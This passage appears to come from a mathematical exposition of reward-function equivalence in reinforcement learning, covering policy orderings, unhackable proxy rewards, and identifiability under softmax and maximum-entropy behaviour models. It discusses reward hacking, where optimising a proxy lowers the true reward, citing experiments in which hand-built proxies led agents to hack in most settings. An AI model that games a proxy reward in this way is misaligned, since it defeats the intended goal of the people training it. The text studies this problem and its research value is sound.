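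The relation arises because occupancy measures have to balance. An agent can be in a state $x$ only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so

$$\sum_a d_\pi(x,a) = \mu_0(x) + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \tau(x \mid s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).$$

Each state gives one such equation, and the equations are independent. They constrain a vector of $|S||A|$ numbers, so all occupancy measures lie in a flat space of $|S||A| - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. In the two-state environment, this space is a plane. With 10 states and 4 actions, it is a 30-dimensional space inside a 40-dimensional one.

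Each balance equation also corresponds to a shaping term. If we shape a reward with a potential of 1 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere, a policy's value changes by $\gamma$ times its discounted arrivals at $x$, minus its discounted visits to $x$. By the equation above, this change is $-\mu_0(x)$ for every policy. Shaping cannot affect the ordering because it changes the reward only in directions in which occupancy measures do not vary.

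Do the occupancy measures fill the space, or could they lie on some thin surface inside it? Take any vector $d$ with positive entries that satisfies the balance equations, and define a policy by

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

For a fixed policy, the balance equations have only one solution, so $d$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. A policy that takes every action with positive probability also visits every state, so if we move its occupancy measure slightly in any direction within the space, the result is still the occupancy measure of some policy. The occupancy measures therefore contain an open region of full dimension. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion using invariance of domain, a theorem of topology.

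### From equal orderings to matching rewards

Suppose $R$ and $R'$ order all policies the same way. Let $d_0$ be an occupancy measure inside the open region, and let $v$ be a direction within the space along which $J$ does not change, so $r \cdot v = 0$. For small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has occupancy measure $d_0 + \varepsilon v$, and it ties under $R$ with any policy whose occupancy measure is $d_0$. The two policies must then also tie under $R'$, so $r' \cdot v = 0$.

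So $J'$ is level in every direction in which $J$ is level, and the same argument works with the two rewards exchanged. Their level sets are parallel. Two linear functions that vanish in exactly the same directions are multiples of each other, which gives $r' \cdot v = c\,(r \cdot v)$ for every direction $v$ in the space. The factor $c$ must be positive, since a negative one would reverse the ordering. (If all policies tie under $R$, they also tie under $R'$, and any positive $c$ will do.) Hence

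$$J'(\pi) = c\,J(\pi) + b \quad \text{for all } \pi.$$

The result depends on $J$ being linear in the occupancy measure. The function $J^3$ would also preserve the ordering, but unless $J$ is constant, $J^3$ is not linear, so no reward function produces it.

The last step goes from values back to rewards. Multiplying $R$ by $c$ and shaping the result with a potential of $-b$ on the initial states and 0 elsewhere produces a reward $R''$ that gives every policy $\pi$ the value $cJ(\pi) + b$. Each policy has the same value under $R'$, so the difference $r' - r''$ has a dot product of zero with every occupancy measure.

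The entries of an occupancy measure always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the flat space containing the occupancy measures does not contain the origin. Their span therefore has one more dimension than that space, $|S|(|A|-1) + 1$ in total, and the vectors perpendicular to all of them form a space of $|S| - 1$ dimensions. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states produces a space of such vectors that also has $|S| - 1$ dimensions, so all the perpendicular vectors are shaping terms, including $r' - r''$. After correcting for this term, any remaining difference between the two reward functions has an expected value of zero for each state and action, which makes it successor redistribution.

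The theorem implies that the potential is zero at terminal states. Remaining in a terminal state $s$ gives zero reward under both reward functions, and shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s)$, so $\Phi(s)$ must be zero.

With 10 states, 4 actions and no terminal states, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each transition. Redistribution leaves 360 dimensions free because it preserves only the 40 expected rewards. Shaping frees another 10, and scaling one more. A policy ordering fixes the remaining 29 dimensions, whereas the optimal policies only determine which of finitely many classes the reward function belongs to.

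Skalse and Abate show that the optimal policies always determine the ordering of all policies only in environments with one state and two actions. In other environments, they can still determine it for particular rewards. For example, if we learn that $a$ and $b$ tie for best in the three-action task, a policy's value depends only on how often it picks $c$, so policies that pick $c$ less often rank higher.

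### The effect of randomised policies

The three-action task has three rewards to specify. Shaping and scaling each account for one dimension, which leaves a single number. We can read this number as the break-even probability $q$ at which picking $a$ with probability $q$ and $c$ otherwise is exactly as good as always picking $b$. Under $R_1$ this means $3q = 2$, so $q = 2/3$.

| Reward | Value of $b$ | Value of an even mix of $a$ and $c$ | Break-even $q$ |
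|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ = (3, 2, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| $R_3$ = (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| $R_4$ = (7, 5, 1) | 5 | 4 | 2/3 |

All three rewards rank the deterministic policies the same way, with $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last. The rankings under $R_1$ and $R_3$ differ once we include randomised policies. Always picking $b$ is better than the even mix under $R_1$ (2 against 1.5) but worse under $R_3$ (1 against 1.5).

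$R_4$ passes the test because it equals $2R_1 + 1$, which is $R_1$ scaled by 2 and then shaped with a potential of $-1$ at the start. $R_5$ also passes, since it equals $R_1 + 5$. $R_2$ already fails on the deterministic policies, because it ranks $c$ above $b$.

Randomised policies make such a difference because their ranking depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there are finitely many ways to order them. With randomisation, each break-even probability gives a different ordering.

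The theorem assumes that every state is reachable because an unreachable state's rewards affect no policy's value, so we could change them freely without changing the ranking. None of the three permitted changes depends on the starting distribution $\mu_0$, so if two rewards give the same policy ranking for one distribution from which every state is reachable, they do so for all distributions. However, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities and shaping depends on the discount, so changing either can change whether two rewards give the same ranking.

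Two rewards can order policies the same way under every transition function even when shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example. One reward is 1 when action $a_1$ in state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ and 0.5 when it leads to $s_2$. The other swaps these two values, and both are zero everywhere else. Whatever the transition probabilities, the expected reward for taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ is either positive for both or zero for both. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take $a_1$ in $s_1$, or rank all policies equally if that expected reward is zero.

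### Unhackable pairs

A designer who optimises a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, may not need the two to agree exactly. Perhaps it is enough that they never disagree outright. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair that they rank in strictly opposite ways:

$$J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J'(\pi_1) > J'(\pi_2).$$

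A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching from one policy to another never increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. Either reward may still rank two policies equally when the other ranks one of them higher.

Unhackability is symmetric but not transitive, so it does not divide rewards into equivalence classes. The zero reward breaks transitivity, as it did for overlapping optimal policies, because it is unhackable with respect to both $R_1$ and $-R_1$.

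The definition seems to allow proxies that are simpler than the true reward. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that gives (1, 1, 0) for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot's choice is deterministic. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can ignore differences between the rooms' true rewards depends on the size of those differences. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 2) but not if they are (1, 1.5, 3), because the true reward for cleaning the kitchen alone is then higher than for cleaning both other rooms.

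Even the proxies that worked fail once policies can be randomised. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a true value of 1 but a proxy value of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a value of 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy reverses the ranking of the two.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset (roughly, if it has some volume in the space of policies), then for any unhackable pair of rewards, either both rewards order the policies in that set the same way or one of them assigns every policy in it the same value. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition.

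The reason is easiest to see if the agent may toss a biased coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on, depending on the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is indifferent between all policies. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. For any other policy, each reward has a break-even probability at which a toss between the best and worst policies is exactly as good as that policy. If the two break-even probabilities differ, a toss with a probability halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. For $b$, the break-even probabilities were 2/3 under $R_1$ and 1/3 under $R_3$, and halfway between them is the even mix that ranked differently against $b$ under the two rewards.

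A policy that tosses a coin once at the start is not usually stationary. In a corridor, for example, tossing once and walking left or right to the end is different from tossing at every step. The proof for stationary policies therefore returns to the geometry of occupancy measures. If the level sets of $J$ and $J'$ cross at a point inside the open region, they divide the area around it into four wedges, and in one of them $J$ is higher than at the crossing while $J'$ is lower. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same level sets and increase in the same direction across them.

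For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that any reward has an unhackable partner that orders the policies differently and is not indifferent between all of them. Their theorem assumes only that two policies have different occupancy measures, which is slightly too weak. If there are just two policies and the first reward prefers one of them, a partner that is not indifferent must either give the same order or reverse it. Three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on one line are enough.

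The proof turns the reward vector gradually from $r$ towards $-r$, along a path where no reward makes all policies equally good. Every strict preference must eventually reverse, and it must become a tie first. The first change in the ordering therefore creates a tie without reversing any preference, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to the original. In the three-action task, for example, we can lower the reward for $b$ from 2 until it ties with $c$. The result, (3, 0, 0), is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ on the three deterministic policies.

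Even on a finite set of policies, the geometry limits which policies a proxy can make tie. In the two-state environment, suppose a reward ranks the policies, from worst to best, as "always go to 0", "stay put", "always go to 1", "always switch". A simpler reward can make the first two tie. But if "stay put" and "always go to 1" tie and no other preference reverses, the linear relation between the four policies' values forces all four values to be equal.

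A proxy that is unhackable on a finite set of policies may or may not stay unhackable on an infinite set without an open subset. The proxy (3, 0, 0) remains unhackable with respect to $R_1$ if we add every mixture of $b$ and $c$ to the deterministic policies, because all these mixtures tie at 0 under the proxy. If we add the mixtures of $a$ and $c$ instead, it becomes hackable. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, describes the exceptions for finite sets as unlikely to help much in practice, because they come from small perturbations of the original reward.

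### Where the whole ordering is needed

Training that stops early is the clearest case. Suppose an agent begins by always picking $b$, and training with $R_3$ moves it first to an even mix of $a$ and $c$, then to always picking $a$. Its value under $R_3$ rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 3, but its value under $R_1$ falls from 2 to 1.5 before rising to 3. If training stops at the even mix, the agent does worse under $R_1$ than it did before training, even though finishing the run would have done no harm.

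Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify a task with an ordering of policies rather than with a best policy, mainly because the optimum is hard to reach. Skalse and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how modern training will proceed, and that improving the optimiser can suddenly produce qualitatively new behaviour. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

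A reward used to choose between finished policies only has to order those policies correctly. If they are the three deterministic policies, $R_3$ works as well as $R_1$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the general definition of hackability particularly strict and instead proves a guarantee for just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the learned reward.

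The full ordering also determines when a single reward can replace several objectives. Suppose a task has rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$ (here any $k$ rewards, not those in the table) and a rule that ranks policies by their $k$ values. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i$ does. Moving in a direction that changes none of the $k$ values cannot change the ranking, so it cannot change the policy's value under the single reward either. Only weighted sums of the $R_i$ have this property, up to the usual changes that preserve the ordering.

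For many sensible rules, no single reward ranks all policies the same way. For example, an agent might choose once between an action worth (1, 0) on two objectives and one worth (0, 1). If we rank policies by their worse objective, each action alone scores 0, while an even mix scores 0.5. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because if the two actions tie, so does every mixture of them. Apart from degenerate cases, Skalse and Abate obtain the same negative result for maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, for counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and for using a second reward only to break ties in the first. If a task specified only a target policy rather than a full ranking, the question would be trivial, because every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward.

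Rewriting a learned reward in a more readable form requires a notion of equivalence that permits some changes but not too many. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* uses only potential shaping, which preserves the policy ordering under any transition probabilities, and searches for rewards that are mostly zero or change smoothly over time. In one test, the original reward was 1 at a single goal square in a 10 × 10 grid, and various shaping terms, some of them random, were added to it. The search recovered something close to the original. When rewards were learned from simulated demonstrations or preference comparisons in the same grids, the rewritten versions were still hard to read, which suggested that the learned rewards contained real errors and were not just shaped versions of the true one.

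### Is the requirement too strict?

$R_1$ and $R_3$ disagree about how to rank $b$ and the even mix of $a$ and $c$, but nobody would deploy either policy when $a$ is available, so this disagreement arguably shouldn't count against a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should instead set a threshold for the true reward and count only cases that fall below it.

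Requiring two reward functions to agree only on the ordering of good policies is no weaker than requiring them to agree on the ordering of all policies. Policy value is linear in the occupancy measure, so the ordering on any open set of policies, however small, fixes the ordering everywhere. Skalse and colleagues apply this to policies within any fixed distance $\varepsilon > 0$ of the optimum and to nearly deterministic policies. In both cases, unhackability still requires either the same ordering or indifference.

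In the three-action task, $R_1$ and $R_3$ can rank two agents in opposite orders even when both agents are close to optimal under either reward. Suppose one agent picks $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ otherwise, and another picks $a$ 95% of the time and $c$ otherwise. Under $R_1$ their values are 2.9 and 2.85, so the first ranks higher. Under $R_3$ they are 2.8 and 2.85, so the second ranks higher.

However, choosing the wrong one of these agents loses only 0.05 under $R_1$, while choosing the even mix over $b$ loses 0.5. The exact notion is severe because it counts both errors equally, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". They suggest ignoring a reversed pair unless the true values differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two near-optimal agents would no longer count against $R_3$, but $b$ and the even mix still would.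 Distances between rewards that build on the policy ordering also account for the size of such losses.

Their other concern is that hackability ignores how likely training is to reach a given policy. Complicated behaviour that the proxy scores badly and the true reward scores well is usually no threat, because optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviour of this kind is more worrying because it may appear early in training, when proxy and true reward still rise together, and give people confidence in a proxy that later leads the agent to behave worse. Skalse and colleagues therefore propose weighting reversed pairs by the probability of encountering them, though this requires assumptions about the optimiser that their theory avoids.

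They also stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. But they consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

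## Having the same entropy-regularised policy

Researchers can observe an agent's behaviour, but they cannot directly observe its ranking of all policies. Real behaviour is seldom optimal. People sometimes take worse options, and they usually take slightly worse ones more often than terrible ones. If an agent's mistakes follow a known pattern of this kind, researchers can infer both the policy ordering and the scale of the reward from its behaviour alone.

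### Two softmax agents

The simplest such pattern is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A^\star(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta > 0$ is the inverse temperature. When it is close to zero, all actions are almost equally likely, and when it is large, the agent almost always takes an optimal one. At $\beta = 1$, each extra point of shortfall makes an action about 2.7 times less likely.

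The other standard model, maximum causal entropy, starts from a different objective. Entropy measures how random a choice is. The entropy of a policy in state $s$, written $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, is the average value of $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$ over the actions the policy picks there. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action and $\log n$ if it picks evenly among $n$ actions. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy:

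$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1}) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H(\pi(\cdot \mid S_t))\Big)\right].$$

The best policy for this objective is also a softmax, but of a function called the soft Q-function:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{H}}_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a'))}, \qquad Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\mathrm{soft}}(S')\big],$$

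$$V^{\mathrm{soft}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a)).$$

The soft value $V^{\mathrm{soft}}$ is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest $Q^{\mathrm{soft}}$ in the state and exceeds it by at most $(\log |A|)/\beta$.

The two agents differ in how they plan. A Boltzmann-rational agent works out what each action is worth on the assumption that it will act optimally from the next step onwards. It then chooses noisily, and does the same again at the next step. A maximum-entropy agent allows for its own future randomness and counts that randomness as a benefit. If there is only one decision to make, or if every action leads to the same next state, the two policies coincide. This is the case in the running example, where both agents behave as follows at $\beta = 1$:

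| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ = (3, 2, 0) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| $R_2$ = (3, 0, 2) | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.259 |
| $R_3$ = (3, 1, 0) | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| $R_4$ = (7, 5, 1) | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| $R_5$ = (8, 7, 5) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

Only $R_5$ is still equivalent to $R_1$. $R_4$ ranks all policies as $R_1$ does, but its gaps are twice as large, so the agent makes fewer mistakes.

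### From probabilities back to rewards

Skalse and colleagues invert the softmax to prove that, at a fixed $\beta$, each of these policies determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Positive scaling is no longer permitted.

Take the logarithm of the Boltzmann-rational policy. In each state, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $\beta A^\star(s,a)$ minus a constant that is the same for every action. The best action has an advantage of zero, so subtracting its log-probability removes the constant:

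$$A^\star(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \max_{a'} \log \pi(a' \mid s)\Big).$$

For $R_1$ at $\beta = 1$, the log-probabilities are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349. Subtracting the largest from each gives 0, −1 and −3, which are the advantages of $a$, $b$ and $c$ under $R_1$.

The next step goes from advantages to rewards. By the definition of the advantage,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')] = A^\star(s,a) + V^\star(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\star(S')].$$

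Suppose $R'$ produces the same policy, and therefore the same advantages, but has optimal values $V'^\star$. Write the same equation for $R'$, subtract, and set $\Phi = V^\star - V'^\star$. The advantages cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s).$$

So the expected rewards differ by potential shaping, and any further difference between $R$ and $R'$ is successor redistribution. Conversely, neither potential shaping nor successor redistribution affects the advantages, so neither affects the policy.

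For the maximum-entropy policy, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\mathrm{soft}}(s)$, and the definition of $Q^{\mathrm{soft}}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')] = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V^{\mathrm{soft}}(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\mathrm{soft}}(S')].$$

If two rewards have the same entropy-regularised policy, subtracting their equations again leaves only a shaping term, with $\Phi$ equal to the difference in soft values. Conversely, shaping lowers $Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in the state, and the policy stays the same because a softmax does not change when all its inputs shift equally.

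Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the remaining freedom explicit. Fix a policy that gives every action positive probability, and choose any function $v$ on the states. Exactly one reward on state-action pairs has this policy as its entropy-regularised optimum and $v$ as its soft value function. We obtain it by putting $v$ in place of $V^{\mathrm{soft}}$ in the last equation. (If there are terminal states, their zero rewards already fix $v$ there.)

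If we choose $v = 0$, the reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and every state has the same soft value, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. Any softmax behaviour, however far-sighted it looks, could therefore come from an agent that cares only about the next step. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

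With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy consists of 30 independent probabilities, and the entropy-regularised policy fixes 30 of the 40 dimensions of the expected rewards. The policy ordering fixes 29, because it does not determine the scale of the rewards.

### Temperature and scale

Multiplying a reward by $c$ has the same effect on either policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, this is because the advantages scale by $c$. For the maximum-entropy agent, the policy that maximises $cR$ plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy also maximises $R$ plus $1/(c\beta)$ times the entropy.

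Because $R_4 = 2R_1 + 1$, halving $\beta$ cancels the doubling, so $R_4$ at $\beta = 1/2$ gives exactly the same probabilities as $R_1$ at $\beta = 1$. An observer who doesn't know the temperature therefore can't tell a careful agent with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. If we require only that two rewards produce the same policy at some pair of possibly different temperatures, the permitted changes are shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, the same changes that preserve the policy ordering.

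A wrong guess about the temperature is therefore harmless if the learner wants only the ordering. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error about the demonstrator is harmless in this sense. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right policy ordering for every reward if and only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational at some temperature. The temperature may even depend on the reward. The matching theorem for the maximum-entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on the entropy bonus and nothing else. (The printed proof multiplies this weight by the scaling constant where it should divide, but the theorem stands.)

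These conditions are narrower than they may seem, because the same temperature must apply in every state. Suppose an agent faces two decisions, each with a gap of 1 between the better and the worse action, but its log-odds of choosing the better action are twice as large in the second. A learner that assumes one temperature will infer that the second gap is twice as large, and will misjudge policies that do well at one decision and badly at the other.

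### When mistakes are informative

An optimal agent picks $a$ under $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, but a softmax agent behaves differently under each. We can tell how much worse one mistake is than another from how much less often the softmax agent makes it. Under $R_1$ at $\beta = 1$, it picks $b$ about 7.4 times as often as $c$, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their rewards, 2.

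A softmax agent also has a positive probability of visiting every reachable state, because it gives every action positive probability. In the earlier example, an agent could finish at once for a reward of 3 or take a detour, worth at most 1.8, to a state $d$ with final rewards of 2 and 1. An optimal agent never visits $d$, but a Boltzmann-rational agent at $\beta = 1$ goes there 23% of the time and, once there, takes the better action 73% of the time. With enough trajectories from either kind of softmax agent, we can therefore learn its policy in every reachable state.

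All this depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Randomness alone isn't enough to distinguish the reward functions. An agent that picks its best action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, whatever they are worth, behaves identically under $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ will conclude that $b$ and $c$ are both $\log(0.9/0.05) \approx 2.89$ worse than $a$. This number comes from the agent's error rate, not its reward.

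Skalse and Abate show that the same learner, which uses the Boltzmann-rational model, still recovers the correct optimal policies from any demonstrator that takes every action with positive probability and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. Boltzmann rationality is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect optimality for finding the best policy, but a fragile one for learning how much worse the other policies are.

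The theorem applies at any finite $\beta$, but in practice a nearly optimal demonstrator is almost as uninformative as an optimal one. Under $R_1$ at $\beta = 10$, the agent picks $c$ about once for every $10^{13}$ times it picks $a$. That ratio determines the reward of $c$, but nobody will ever collect enough choices to estimate it.

### A room full of worthless options

In the examples so far, the softmax agent's most likely action has been optimal. This is always true of a Boltzmann-rational agent, but a maximum-entropy agent can be much more likely to take a bad action than an optimal one.

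For example, suppose the number of actions differs between states and the terminal state has only one action, so the entropy bonus stops when the episode ends and ending has value 0. At the start, the agent can stop and receive a reward of 1, or enter a room for a reward of 0. The room offers 100 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

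For a Boltzmann-rational agent, stopping is worth 1 and entering is worth 0, so it stops 73% of the time. For the maximum-entropy agent, the room has a soft value of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, all of it from the entropy of an even choice among 100 actions. Discounting reduces this to 4.14, which is still far more than 1, and the agent enters with probability

$$\frac{e^{4.14}}{e^{4.14} + e^{1}} \approx 0.96.$$

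The entropy-seeking agent's average reward is about 0.04, while an agent that tossed a fair coin at the start would average 0.5. The entropy-seeking agent is still maximising its own objective, in which 100 options with zero reward count for more than a reward of 1. Lowering the temperature raises $\beta$, and once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.1 the agent stops more often than it enters.

Two rewards with the same maximum-entropy policy also agree on which actions are optimal, even if that policy mostly takes suboptimal ones. This is because the rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution, neither of which changes which actions are optimal. To find those actions, however, an observer has to solve for the optimal policy rather than just pick the most frequent action.

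We can check this by using the log-probabilities as the reward. Stopping has a log-probability of −3.19, entering has −0.04, and each action in the room has −4.61. Stopping is then worth −3.19, and entering is worth $-0.04 + 0.9 \times (-4.61) = -4.19$. Stopping is better by exactly 1, as it was under the true reward, even though the agent almost never stops.

Confusing the two models is a serious error here, in either direction. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and watches the maximum-entropy agent will conclude that entering is better by about 3.1. Now suppose entering has a reward of 2 and is the better choice, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator enters 73% of the time. A learner that assumes maximum entropy expects the 100 options to make the agent enter much more often, so it infers that stopping is better by about 3.1.

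### The same model in econometrics

Economists reached the maximum-entropy model by another route, the dynamic discrete choice model, in which the agent is perfectly rational but the observer cannot see part of its utility. This hidden part is a random shock $\varepsilon(a)$ for every action at each step. The agent sees these shocks before it chooses, and picks the action with the highest total of value and shock. In the classical version, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, this is the same model as maximum causal entropy with $\beta = 1$.

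The key fact is that the maximum of Gumbel variables is another Gumbel variable. A standard Gumbel shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If action $i$ has value $q_i$, the probability that every total falls below $x$ is

$$\prod_i \exp\big(-e^{-(x - q_i)}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_i e^{q_i}\Big).$$

This is the original distribution shifted by $\log \sum_i e^{q_i}$. Once we centre the shocks at zero, the best total has mean $\log \sum_i e^{q_i}$, which is the soft value. A similar calculation shows that action $i$ has the highest total with probability $e^{q_i} / \sum_j e^{q_j}$, which is the softmax. The two models lead to the same equations and behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

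Entering the room of 100 worthless options looks much more sensible if each option comes with a private shock of mean zero. The best option is then worth 4.61 on average, so someone who can see the shocks before choosing has good reason to go in. A shopper may walk past a vending machine into a large bookshop for the same reason. The same behaviour could therefore come from an agent that enjoys randomness or from one that has reasons the observer can't see. In the second case, the optimal policy for $R$ alone is not what the agent wants, because $R$ is only part of its utility. A Boltzmann-rational agent can also be explained this way, as one that responds to the current shock but plans as if there would be no more.

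The identification result also appeared earlier in economics. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between the values of actions, using the same inversion as the one from log-probabilities above. Cao and colleagues credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with a result similar to their own, derived from a different form of randomisation.

Economists usually deal with the remaining ambiguity by imposing a normalisation, an extra condition that picks one reward from the class. A common choice is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise this by fixing the average immediate reward of any chosen reference policy in each state, which leaves exactly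 one reward that fits the behaviour. Suppose we observe the policy of $R_1$ at $\beta = 1$. Setting the reward of $c$ to zero gives (3, 2, 0), and requiring the three rewards to average zero gives (1.33, 0.33, −1.67). If the true reward is $R_5$, both normalisations give the correct differences between the actions' rewards but the wrong absolute values.

The temperature is usually set by convention as well. Van der Laan and colleagues set it to 1 because the data cannot separate it from the scale of the reward. The inferred rewards are then in units of the agent's noise, which works for studying one agent but makes it hard to compare two. If one person's inferred rewards are twice as large as another's, that person may care twice as much or may be more consistent.

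### Using the log-policy as a reward

Many questions can be answered without normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using $\log \pi$ as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies (in units where $\beta = 1$), provided that the transition probabilities and the discount stay the same. In the room example, the gap of 1 between stopping and entering came out exactly right. They also derive estimators of such differences, with valid confidence intervals, without assuming a particular formula for the reward.

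We can also use the log-policy to predict what the agent will do when some options are removed. If $a$ becomes unavailable under $R_1$, the agent will pick $b$ 88% of the time and $c$ 12%, and the prediction is the same for every reward in the class. We could not tell from the optimal policy alone which of the two the agent would prefer. When there are several decisions, removing an option also changes the value of the states that lead to it, so we need to solve the soft equations again.

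If the transitions or the discount change, rewards in the same class can give different policies. This can help someone who observes the agent in both settings. Cao and colleagues show that two sets of behaviour, generated by the same reward under different discounts or transitions, can determine the reward up to an additive constant. The true reward must belong to both settings' classes, and if the settings differ enough, the rewards common to both classes differ only by a constant. With perfectly optimal agents, the best result of this kind also leaves the reward's scale undetermined.

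The settings must differ in a way that affects the agent's choices. In the three-action task, all the actions lead to the same place, so a second discount adds no information and $R_1$ and $R_5$ stay indistinguishable. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

### Finite horizons and finite data

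The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a task that never ends and perfect knowledge of the policy. Cao and colleagues show that a similar ambiguity exists when the task has a fixed number of steps. If the reward may vary over time, the observer can choose a different function $v$ for each step, and only a known final reward determines $v$ at the end. If the reward must stay the same over time, the observer has less freedom to adjust it, and they give conditions under which it can be identified from the behaviour.

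Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and ask how many demonstrations a learner needs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and study a standard method that chooses the weights that make the demonstrations look as close to optimal as possible. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories, whereas earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, which measured error differently, improved only with $1/\sqrt{n}$. They prove that no method can do substantially better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct.

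Their error measure counts a mistake in the weights by how much it affects behaviour. If two sets of weights produce the same trajectories, the difference between them counts as zero, so the rates apply to the part of the reward that demonstrations can reveal. An error about an action the agent almost never takes counts for little. This is sensible when the aim is to imitate the agent, but it could be a problem if someone later uses the reward in a setting where that action matters. The work is purely theoretical, and the best rate that computationally practical methods can achieve with random transitions is still unknown.

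### Where the scale matters

To predict how often an agent will make each choice at a known temperature, a substitute reward function must have the same entropy-regularised policy as the original. $R_5$ can therefore replace $R_1$, but using $R_4$ at $\beta = 1$ would give a probability of about 0.2% for choosing $c$ when the true figure is 3.5%, so an estimate of the risk of a rare mistake would be too low by a factor of 16.

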